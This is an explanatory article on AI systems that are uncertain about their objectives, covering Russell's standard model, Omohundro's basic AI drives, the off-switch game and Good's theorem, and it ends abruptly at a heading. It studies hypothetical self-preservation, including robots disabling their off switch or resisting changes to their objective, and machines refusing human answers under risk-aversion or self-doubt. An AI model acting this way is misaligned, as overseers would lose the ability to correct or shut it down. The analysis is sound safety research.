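# Machines uncertain about their objective: deference, shutdown, and the fixed-objective agent as a limiting case

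## What it means to give a machine an objective

An artificial agent needs a standard for choosing what to do, and its designers normally supply one as an objective, a quantity for the machine to maximize or minimize. In most artificial intelligence (AI) theory, the machine knows this objective exactly. A smaller body of work, much of it by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues, studies machines that must serve a person's objective without fully knowing it, and that treat what the person says and does as evidence about it. This difference matters for safety because uncertainty about the objective changes what a machine has reason to do when someone tries to correct it or switch it off.

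### Basic terms

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an *agent* as an entity that perceives and acts. The definition covers people, corporations and thermostats (a thermostat measures the temperature and turns the boiler on), and it does not imply that the agent acts on anyone else's behalf.

A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. If Ann much prefers coffee to tea, coffee might have utility 10 for her and tea 2. Actions often have uncertain results, so an agent compares their *expected utilities*, which are averages of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. If a machine makes good coffee nine times in ten and otherwise makes nothing, which has utility 0, its expected utility for Ann is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A *reward function* scores each step of a task, which is often easier than scoring the whole outcome when the task has many steps. For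 example, a vacuum robot might get one point for every gram of dirt it picks up.

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before it sees evidence, and its *posterior* is the set it holds afterwards. Suppose a household robot assigns probability 0.5 to Ann wanting coffee and 0.5 to her wanting tea. Ann then walks over to the coffee tin. The robot estimates that 90% of people who want coffee would do this, as would 10% of people who want tea. Its posterior probability that Ann wants coffee is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

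An unreliable coffee machine leaves everyone uncertain about what will happen, while the new robot is uncertain about what Ann would *like* to happen. According to Russell, in the 1980s AI researchers accepted uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions, but still assumed that the machine knew its objective perfectly.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for representing preferences as a single number. They showed that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) gives an example of violating this condition. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New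 York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. The theorem does not restrict *what* an agent prefers, so a perfectly consistent agent can still have a terrible objective.

### The standard model

Some early AI research tried to imitate human thinking, but the field settled on rationality as its notion of intelligence. In this sense, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell calls the resulting approach, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it, the *standard model*.

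In a route planner, for instance, the designer supplies a cost for each stretch of road and a test for having arrived, and the program searches for the sequence of turns that passes the test at the lowest total cost. Reinforcement learning handles cases where the results of actions depend on chance. The designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps.

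Russell finds the same pattern outside AI. Control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. In each case the quantity to optimise comes from outside the procedure, and nothing in the procedure checks whether it is the right one.

He acknowledges that this approach has achieved a lot. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat Ke Jie at Go in 2017, are both examples of it. Board games suit the standard model unusually well because the rules define winning, so the objective leaves nothing out, and the program's only actions are legal moves.

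### Why a fixed objective causes trouble

Russell nonetheless calls the standard model a mistake. Once a machine leaves the laboratory or the game board, he argues, people have very little chance of specifying what they care about completely and correctly. Even the vacuum robot that earns a point per gram of dirt shows the problem, because its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and collect it again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a version of this example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook and presents it alongside the story of King Midas, who got exactly the wish he had stated.

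A reward for a clean floor would close that loophole but still leave out the vase in the robot's path. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a reinforcement learning agent is indifferent to whatever its designer forgot to mention. The designer therefore has to specify both what the agent should do and the much larger set of things it should not do. People easily forget preferences that the world around them already satisfies, such as the preference for an unbroken vase. In other settings, no one person could write down the objective. Russell's example is a system that recommends medical treatments, which has to account for the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and these differ from case to case.

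An incomplete objective does limited harm as long as people can step in. The mathematician Norbert Wiener attached this condition to his 1960 warning that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. The warning applied when they used "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively". Nine years earlier, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In another radio talk that year, he considered "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a remedy, but thought that people would feel greatly humbled even if it worked.

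*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in a conference volume in 2008) gives a reason to doubt that we could rely on turning a machine off. It describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any course of action that ends with it off scores very low by its own measure. A robot that is good at finding high-scoring actions will therefore find ones that keep it from being turned off. The argument doesn't depend on the goal being chess. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Russell's shorter version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

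Suppose a robot's objective is worth 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. The robot always succeeds when nobody interferes, but it sees a 5 per cent chance that Ann will press its off switch on the way. Its expected utility is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. Disabling the switch is the better option for any chance of interference above zero, provided that doing so does not itself lower the robot's utility.

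Omohundro extends the reasoning about the machine's survival to its objective. If someone changes a book-loving agent's objective so that it burns books, the future will contain fewer books, so the agent has reason, by its current objective, to prevent the change. He admits some odd exceptions, such as an agent that would gain by committing itself to retaliate even when doing so would hurt it, and letting its rivals see the commitment. Otherwise he expects capable systems to protect their objectives, right or wrong, which would prevent people from fixing a badly written objective by simply rewriting it.

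Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows this argument easily, but that very smart people still dispute it. The coffee example refutes the common reply that a machine would resist shutdown only if someone had programmed it with a self-preservation instinct, because the robot resists even though survival appears nowhere in its objective.

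A narrower and stronger objection is that the argument applies only if the machine can represent its own shutdown as something that could happen, has some action that affects the chance of it, and searches well enough to find that action. Deep Blue had no such action available, however well it played chess. The argument concerns machines that optimise a fixed goal *well* across a wide range of possible actions, so it has little bearing on a route planner. Omohundro also limits his claim, using "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

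The coffee robot treats the possibility that Ann will press the switch only as a 5 per cent chance of failure, like a power cut. It draws no conclusion from a press about whether Ann wanted the coffee, and on the standard model it has no reason to, because it already treats the objective as known.

### Machines that pursue a person's objective

Russell traces the problem to AI's original definition of intelligence. It makes sense to call people intelligent when their actions serve their own objectives, since people are entitled to have them. Engineers applied the same definition to machines. But it is not rational for people to deploy a machine that pursues a fixed objective when there is a serious chance that this objective differs from theirs. They should want a machine that pursues *their* objectives, which are internal to them and which the machine cannot observe directly.

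Russell calls the older notion of intelligence *unary* because it involves only a machine and its objective, and he describes such machines as *decoupled* from people. The notion that replaces it is *binary*, because a machine's success is judged by reference to a person, whose objective it pursues and from whose behaviour it learns what that objective is. In his terms, uncertainty couples the machine to the person, and he regards the fixed-objective machine as an extreme special case of the new model.

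His book *Human Compatible* (2019) puts the proposal as three principles, meant as guidance for designers and not as rules to write into the software:

1. The machine's sole objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Here, a person's "preferences" cover everything they might care about, however far in the future. "Behaviour" includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and failures to act, and even the artefacts and institutions that people have built. The uncertainty in the second principle is meant to cover every preference a person could conceivably have, so the machine should give each at least some probability, perhaps a tiny one.

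A machine built on these principles has a fixed aim, which is to do well by the person. Its objective is "uncertain" only in the sense that the machine is uncertain what doing well by the person involves. A household robot that sees Ann heading for the coffee tin should conclude that Ann wants coffee, without adopting a goal of having coffee itself.

This last point came out of older research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, a problem Russell posed in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, while the inverse problem is to infer the reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that has never been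 fully resolved. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action could then be a mistake. As a heuristic, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions that make the observed behaviour most clearly better than the alternatives.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in trying to solve Russell's problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people, infers what they want and acts on it. The first is that a robot that learns from someone who wants coffee may end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's aim the human's reward from the start. The second flaw is more fundamental. Inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as an expert doing the task efficiently, as if no robot were there. But someone who wants a robot to learn how to make coffee will explain the steps, show where the spare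 supplies are and let the robot try, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a machine that is uncertain about its objective as a player in a game. They called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, though researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. In the simplest version, a human and a robot act in the same world and share a single payoff, the human's. The human knows what earns that payoff, while the robot starts with only a prior over the possibilities and updates it as it watches the human act. Because they share the payoff, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the rules don't have to require either.

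The arrangement resembles that of an employer and an employee, which economists study as the principal–agent problem, except that the robot in the game, unlike an employee, has no wishes of its own. If it acts against the human's interests, the only cause is missing information. This is a large assumption of the model, since it requires that the designers have already built a machine with the aim in the first principle.

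*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applies the same idea to a robot's decision about whether to leave its off switch working. Russell draws on both papers when he claims that uncertainty about the objective is crucial to building machines that are "provably beneficial" to people. The proofs rest on assumptions about the robot's prior and how well the human chooses, so the claim's strength depends on how often those assumptions hold.

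Such a machine ought to show three behaviours that a fixed objective gives it no general reason for. It should accept correction, so that it stops making coffee when Ann says she would rather have tea. It should accept shutdown, which is harder to explain because a machine that is off can do nothing more for her. And it should ask her what she wants when the answer is worth the interruption. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down and does not try to prevent them. A designer could try to add each behaviour as a separate rule. The more ambitious idea is that all three can follow from the machine's calculation of expected utility, once this includes its uncertainty about what the person wants.

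## When uncertainty about the objective matters and when it averages out

If a machine maximizes expected utility and can get no more evidence about its objective, it acts exactly as if it knew the objective to be the average of all the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as well known. Making a machine uncertain about its objective is therefore not enough to make it accept correction.

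Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to rearrange Ann's kitchen. It thinks she is equally likely to love the result, which is worth +10 to her, or hate it, which is worth −6. Leaving the kitchen alone is worth 0. The expected utility of rearranging is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2, so the robot goes ahead, just as it would if it were certain that the new kitchen was worth 2. Values of +1,000 and −996 would lead to the same choice, because they have the same average.

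### Why the average is enough

Most tasks take more than one step, and researchers usually model them as *Markov decision processes*. Each has five parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ. The transition probabilities do not depend on how the machine reached the current state.

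Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved that averaging works here too. Take any policy π. Together with the transition probabilities, it determines how often the machine should expect to be in each state. Let w(x) be the expected number of visits to state x, where a visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ of a visit. If R(x) is the reward for being in state x, the policy's expected return is

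V(π, R) = Σ w(x) R(x),

where the sum runs over all states. The visits depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the reward. A machine that is unsure about R can therefore average the rewards before doing anything else:

E[V(π, R)] = Σ w(x) E[R(x)] = V(π, R̄),

where R̄ is the average reward function. This is true of every policy, so whichever policy is best for R̄ is also best under uncertainty.

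For example, suppose a cleaning policy leads to three discounted visits to the kitchen and one to the study. Ann either values each kitchen visit at 4 and doesn't care about the study, or values each study visit at 8 and doesn't care about the kitchen. If the two are equally likely, the policy is worth 12 or 8, which averages to 10. Averaging the rewards first gives 2 for the kitchen and 4 for the study, and 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 is also 10.

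*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to infinite sets of states, mainly by swapping the order of two averages, one over the possible reward functions and one over the machine's possible histories. The swap is valid if returns are bounded and if the probability of each history under a given policy does not depend on which reward function is true.

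That independence condition fails when someone who knows the reward can affect what happens. If Ann stops the robot exactly when it is about to do something she would hate, the states it visits depend on what she wants. The visit counts w(x) then vary with R, so we can no longer average the rewards separately.

Without such a connection, an uncertain machine can still look cautious. Suppose Ann likes her flat at either 18 or 24 degrees, and the robot thinks the two equally likely. Her favourite temperature is worth 10 and the other 0, while 21 degrees is worth 6 either way. On average, 18 and 24 degrees are worth 5 each, so the robot picks 21. A designer could have produced the same behaviour with fixed rewards of 5 for 18 degrees, 6 for 21 and 5 for 24.

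The result depends on the machine maximizing *expected* utility. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers machines that have a set of possible reward functions and choose the policy with the best worst-case return. Such a machine may do best by choosing at random. If 21 degrees were not available, either remaining setting could turn out to be worth 0, while a coin toss between them would have an expected value of 5 whichever reward function was correct. No fixed reward function would make the robot prefer the coin toss to both settings, because the value of the toss would be the average of theirs.

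Ramachandran and Amir's method computes a posterior over reward functions from an expert's actions. It then needs a policy that does well across that posterior, which would be hard to search for directly. The theorem lets them estimate the average reward function from samples and solve one ordinary decision process instead. Schwarzer and colleagues train a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, and prove that with enough data its predictions approach the average reward given the observed behaviour.

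In both set-ups, the machine learns about the objective only before it acts. The evidence changes which average it maximizes, but from then on it behaves like a machine with a fixed objective.

### What an answer is worth

Now suppose the robot can ask Ann before it touches the kitchen, she answers truthfully, and asking her doesn't reduce utility. Half the time she says yes and the robot rearranges the kitchen, for a utility of 10, and half the time she says no and it leaves the kitchen alone, for a utility of 0. Asking therefore raises the robot's expected utility from 2 to 5, so the answer is worth 3. The whole gain comes from the cases where Ann says no, because the robot then avoids a loss of 6 that it would otherwise have caused half the time.

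An answer that could not change the robot's choice is useless to it. If Ann would value the new kitchen at either 10 or 2, the robot should rearrange it whatever she says, even if it is very uncertain which number is right.

The same is true of evidence that is too weak. Suppose the robot can't ask Ann but can see her expression when she looks at a picture of the new kitchen, and her expression matches her real opinion 80 per cent of the time. If she smiles, the robot becomes 80 per cent sure that she would love the kitchen, and rearranging is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8. If she frowns, rearranging is worth −2.8, so the robot does nothing. Smiles and frowns are equally likely, so it expects 3.4, which is 1.4 more than if it couldn't see her face. If her expression were right only 60 per cent of the time, rearranging would still be worth 0.4 after a frown. The robot would then rearrange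 the kitchen whether she smiled or frowned, so seeing her face would be worth nothing.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Let a* be the action that the agent would choose now, and write EU for expected utility. After any piece of evidence e, the best available action must be at least as good as a*:

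max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a* | e).

Multiply both sides by the probability of e, and add up over everything the agent might learn. The right-hand side becomes EU(a*), because an agent's current expectation is the average of the expectations it might have after learning. So

Σ P(e) max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a*).

The left-hand side is the value of learning first and then choosing, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The left-hand side is never smaller, because the agent can still choose a* after seeing the evidence. Learning is strictly better if there is some chance that the evidence would make another action better than a*.

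Skyrms shows the same thing with a graph in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990). Let p be the probability that Ann would love the new kitchen. Rearranging it is worth 16p − 6 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the graph of the better option's value is flat at 0 until p reaches 0.375 and then rises in a straight line. If evidence could move p to either side of this bend, the average height of the graph after the evidence is greater than the height at the starting point. Ann's answer moves p from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, where the heights are 0 and 10, so the average rises from 2 to 5. A 60 per cent reliable expression moves p only to 0.4 or 0.6, which are both on the rising line, so the average stays at 2.

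The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1990) had the idea before Good, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s that went unpublished for decades. He concluded that finding something out must bring a gain unless it is irrelevant. The 60 per cent reliable expression seems to conflict with this, since it is relevant but worthless. As Skyrms explains, however, Ramsey's agent can adjust its action continuously, so any change in its beliefs shifts its best choice slightly. The robot has only two options, and a small change in belief may not be enough to move it from one to the other.

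The statistician L. J. Savage also proved the result, in 1954. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) also credits Janina Hosiasson (1931) and David Blackwell (1951) with similar proofs.

A machine that watches people rarely learns anything for certain. It might become only 90 per cent sure that Ann nodded. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, showed that Good's theorem still holds for uncertain evidence of this kind. Skyrms generalizes it further. The essential condition is that the agent trusts its own future beliefs. If it supposes that it will later assign a probability of 0.7 to something, it should assign 0.7 on that supposition now.

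Good's original version rests on several assumptions:

- **The agent maximizes expected utility.**
- **The agent is certain that it will respond to the evidence properly.** It must be sure that it will update by Bayes' rule (philosophers call this *conditionalization*) and then choose the best action by its new beliefs. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. He also imagines a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst option.
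- **The evidence costs nothing.** Interrupting Ann may cost more than her answer is worth.
- **Getting the evidence does not change the situation.** Skyrms's example comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked whether he is sure that it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. Neth notes that a machine's question could similarly change what the person wants.

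Skyrms also points out that the theorem fails in *evidential decision theory*, where an agent judges an action partly by what taking it would indicate about the world. In his example, which builds on Newcomb's problem, a fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. She offers the agent a look inside the closed box. The agent knows that after looking, it will take both the box and the $1,000, whatever it sees. Since taking both is a sign that the box is empty, the agent would rather not look.

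### Why a machine might refuse free information

Neth argues that real machines may well violate Good's assumptions, and that a machine that does can have reason to turn down free information about what people want. He discusses three ways this could happen.

Some machines might be sensitive to risk. In *risk-weighted expected utility theory*, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, an agent can give extra weight to bad outcomes. It values a gamble by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of +10 and a 10 per cent chance of −6 is worth −6 + 0.9² × 16 = 6.96.

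Suppose the kitchen robot works like this and could get a free hint about Ann's taste. In 12 cases out of 100 the hint is discouraging, but Ann would love the kitchen in 7 of those 12. In the other 88 cases the hint is encouraging, and she would love the kitchen in 83 of them. After a discouraging hint, the robot would value rearranging at −6 + (7/12)² × 16, or about −0.6, so it would leave the kitchen alone. Before getting the hint, the robot therefore faces an 83 per cent chance of +10, a 12 per cent chance of 0 and a 5 per cent chance of −6. It values this at −6 + 0.95² × 6 + 0.83² × 10, or about 6.3, which is less than the 6.96 it expects without the hint, so it would rather not have the hint. A robot that maximized ordinary expected utility would lose nothing by hearing it, since after a discouraging hint it would still expect about 3.3 from rearranging and would go ahead.

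Machines might also use *imprecise probabilities*, which are ranges used when the evidence doesn't support a single number. Suppose Ann will answer the robot's question with a nod or a shake of the head, and the robot has no idea which of them means yes where she comes from. Before she answers, it assigns a probability of exactly 0.5 to her loving the kitchen. After either gesture, that probability becomes the whole range from 0 to 1. If the robot judges each action by the worst probability in the range, the value of rearranging drops from 2 to −6. The robot will then do nothing and get 0, so it prefers that she not answer.

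Neth's remaining argument, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, concerns machines that do maximize expected utility but are not certain that they will update correctly. It shows that rationality can require such a machine to refuse free and relevant information. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that Ann would love the kitchen, rearranging it right away is worth 9.84, and a truthful answer would raise this to 9.9. But the robot thinks that a fault might make it believe the opposite of what she tells it. It would then rearrange the kitchen only if she hated the idea, and its expected utility would be −0.06. If the probability of the fault is more than about 0.6 per cent, the robot should avoid hearing the answer.

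A machine has good reasons for such doubts. Updating by Bayes' rule is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it, which means no known method does either efficiently in every case. Machines are also physical objects, and their updating mechanisms can break. Neth expects sufficiently advanced machines to realise this about themselves.

One reply is that if sensitivity to risk or ambiguity makes machines dangerous, designers shouldn't build machines that have it. Neth credits this reply to an anonymous referee and considers it reasonable. But he thinks leaving out this sensitivity would be a significant drawback, because many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want the machines that act for them to be too.

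That may be an acceptable drawback. The reply is much weaker against a machine's doubts about its own updating, because designers can't choose to build a machine that always updates perfectly. But it is unclear how often these doubts would matter. A kitchen robot that gave even odds would refuse Ann's answer only if it put the chance of a fault above 37.5 per cent. Small doubts lead to refusal only when the machine is already nearly certain, and then it expects to lose very little by refusing. Ann could still lose a lot if the robot's near-certainty is mistaken.

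Neth also grants for the sake of argument that decision theory is a sensible way to describe AI systems, though he observes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility.

### Information that arrives while the machine runs

Russell accepts that if nothing will ever resolve uncertainty about the objective, designers can average it out, leaving an ordinary decision problem with a definite objective. But he points out that this step is invalid if more evidence about the objective might arrive. He therefore sees the main difference between the standard model and his alternative, the uncertain-objective model, as being that in his model information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it runs.

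By this criterion, a machine that learns its objective from human behaviour and then stops learning belongs to the standard model, however much data it learned from. So does a machine that keeps observing people but doesn't connect what they do with what they want. The coffee robot described earlier had reason to disable its off switch. Making it unsure whether the coffee is worth 0.5 or 1.5 to Ann, with equal probability, doesn't change that as long as it treats a press of the switch like a power cut, because the average value is still 1.

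*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines an intermediate case, an assistance game in which the machine learns the true reward function at some later time. Until then, it can only collect the average reward, but afterwards it can do whatever is best under the true reward function. Its best policy balances the two periods, so it may give up some average reward now to reach a state from which it could do well under many different reward functions. A robot that expected to learn Ann's taste next month might keep her old shelves in the garage, even if throwing them away had a slightly higher average reward today. If it expected never to learn her taste, it would throw the shelves away, because only the average reward would matter.

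An off switch can carry the same kind of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the averaging argument assumes the agent can't learn any more about its reward function, which is false if a person decides whether to switch the agent off based on what she wants. Good's theorem gives the robot a reason to learn Ann's decision, but not by itself a reason to obey it, because a robot that leaves the decision to her can't go ahead if she says no.

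## The incentive to leave the off switch working

If Ann says no only when an action would be bad for her, a robot loses nothing by leaving the decision to her, because after a no it would want to stop anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this for a small game in which a robot makes one decision and a human makes at most one more.

### The moves and the payoffs

The robot has a particular action in mind, such as booking a hotel for Ann. Let U be the utility of that action to her. Ann knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over what U might be. It moves first and has three options:

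1. It can act at once, without giving Ann a chance to stop it. Disabling its off switch is one way of doing this.
2. It can switch itself off, in which case nothing happens.
3. It can defer, which means telling Ann what it would like to do and waiting. She then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

The table gives the payoff for each combination of choices. The robot gets the same payoff as Ann because it aims to serve her interests.

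| Robot's move | If Ann would stop the action | If Ann would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

Setting the value of being switched off to 0 only fixes the point from which U is measured. If Ann would have no room without the booking, U is how much better or worse the hotel is for her than having no room.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Ann can't simply write down her utility function. She may have told the robot a good deal about what she likes, and its distribution over U represents the doubt that remains. Some of this doubt may be about facts. For example, Ann might know that the hotel is next to a building site when the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this as a reason why even a robot that knew her utility function exactly could need an off switch, since it might still choose something she knows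 to be disastrous. The game treats doubt about facts and doubt about her preferences alike, because both enter it only through the robot's distribution over U.

The game is meant to be simple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present it, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract model of messier situations with many people, many machines, deception or physical force. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress that it fits any case in which an agent could leave a decision to a human, not just cases involving a switch.

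### Why deferring is never worse

Let π(U) be the probability that Ann allows the action when its utility is U. Deferring yields U if she allows the action and 0 if she doesn't, so its expected utility is E[π(U)U]. The robot's *incentive to defer*, written Δ, is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

The robot should defer if Δ is positive. If Δ is negative, it should act at once when E[U] is above 0 and switch itself off when E[U] is below 0.

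In Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper, the human makes no mistakes, so she stops the action when U is negative and allows it otherwise. The theorem states that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0.

To prove this, split the robot's expectation into the good that the action might do and the harm that it might do:

G = P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]

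L = P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

Neither number can be negative. If the robot acts at once, it gets the good and the harm together, so acting is worth G − L. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers, Ann allows everything that contributes to G and blocks everything that contributes to L, so deferring is worth G. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G. Since Δ compares deferring with the better of the two,

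Δ = min{G, L}.

This can't be negative. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, then G and L are both positive, and so is Δ.

The robot can reach the same conclusion without the algebra. If Ann lets it go ahead, the action is good for her, and if she stops it, the action would have been bad for her, so the robot is right to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this reasoning still works when the robot is highly confident that the action is good.

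The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the robot's distribution over U. Wängberg and colleagues group the possible values of U by sign, because the human's choice depends only on the sign. If the human makes no mistakes, the robot needs only three numbers: the probability that U is positive, its average when positive, and its average when negative.

In this case, the theorem also gives the robot a reason to obey Ann as well as listen to her. Neth observes that in the original game it makes no difference whether her answer takes effect automatically or the robot hears it first and then chooses. If she refuses, the robot learns that U is negative and would choose to stop. Listening and obeying can differ only when her answer could be wrong or the robot could have reason to avoid hearing it.

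### The hotel example

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) illustrates the game with a robot assistant that can book its owner into an expensive hotel. The robot doesn't know how much she will like the hotel or mind the price. It thinks U is equally likely to be any number from −40 to 60.

Booking at once is worth the average of this range, which is 10. If the robot defers, there is a 60 per cent chance that the owner will like the plan and allow it. In that case U lies between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. There is a 40 per cent chance that she will refuse, which gives a utility of 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

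Russell also considers a less promising hotel, with a range from −60 to 40. If the robot could only book or switch itself off, it would switch itself off, because booking is worth −10 on average. Neth adds a case in which the robot is 90 per cent sure the owner will like the hotel, with a range from −10 to 90.

| Range of U | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
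| −60 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

All three ranges are 100 wide, so the robot is equally uncertain about U in each. The incentive to defer nevertheless differs by a factor of 16, because it depends on how much of the range lies on the other side of zero from the robot's best guess. For a range from −b to c that is mostly positive, the harm that Ann would prevent is

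L = b² / 2(b + c).

With the width held at 100, cutting b from 40 to 10 divides both the chance of harm and the average harm when harm occurs by 4, which gives the factor of 16. If the whole range were above zero, Δ would be exactly 0 and the robot would have no preference between asking and booking.

Theorem 1 requires only some incentive, so 0.5 is enough, but it is small. The robot would lose it if interrupting the owner lowered the payoff by more than 0.5, or if slightly more than 1 per cent of her answers were wrong. The incentive also measures only what the *robot* expects to gain from her answer. If the robot's range is wrong and she would hate the hotel, she has much more than 0.5 at stake.

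Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a human who makes no mistakes, the incentive works out as

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. When μ and σ are both 10, Δ is about 0.83. Doubling σ raises it to about 4.0, while doubling μ instead lowers it to about 0.08. The plots are symmetric around μ = 0, since a robot that expects the action to be bad has the same use for Ann's answer as one that expects it to be equally good. As σ shrinks towards 0, so does Δ.

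### Replacing the human with a coin

Suppose the robot's off switch is connected to a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the robot carries out its plan, and if it lands tails, the robot switches off. For the first hotel, deferring to the coin is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, less than the 10 the robot expects from booking at once. For the second hotel, deferring is worth −5, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

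A different coin wouldn't help. If the switch lets the action through with some fixed probability p, whatever U is, then deferring is worth

p × E[U] + (1 − p) × 0.

The expected payoff from deferring to the coin always lies between 0 and E[U], so it can't exceed the larger of the two. At best it equals the larger, for instance when E[U] is 0 or when the coin always gives the answer the robot would have chosen.

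A coin that comes up heads 60 per cent of the time would allow the first hotel exactly as often as the owner does, but deferring to it is worth only 6, compared with 18 for deferring to her. The difference of 12 comes entirely from *when* she says yes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this difference to distinguish a person at the switch from a lightning strike, since both can turn the robot off but only the person does so more often when U is low.

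The robot's incentives depend on how it models Ann, whatever she is really like. The coffee robot described earlier in effect modelled her as a coin that comes up heads 95 per cent of the time, so it would have disabled the switch even if she had only ever pressed it for excellent reasons.

The theorem therefore requires the robot to be unsure whether the action is good for Ann, and to expect her decision to depend on whether it is. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to Ann even if her judgement is perfect, so the slightest doubt about her judgement is enough to make it stop deferring.

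### Why the robot doesn't switch itself off

In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure whether its action would help or harm Ann does better by deferring to her than by switching itself off. The difference is G, the expected good from the cases where she would let it act, and G is above 0 as long as the robot sees any chance that the action would help her. So uncertainty doesn't give the robot a reason to switch itself off all the time to avoid doing harm, as a designer might worry it would.

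The second hotel shows this best. The robot expects the booking to be bad, so without the option of deferring it would switch itself off and get 0. But there is a 40 per cent chance that the owner would like the hotel, and the average utility if she does is 20, so proposing it is worth 8. If the booking is as bad as the robot expects, she will refuse it, and nobody will be worse off than if the robot had never proposed it.

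Earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) tried to add acceptance of shutdown to a given utility function, and could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure of the sign of U strictly prefers deferring to the human over either option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim this as the main advantage of their approach.

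### Where the robot's belief comes from

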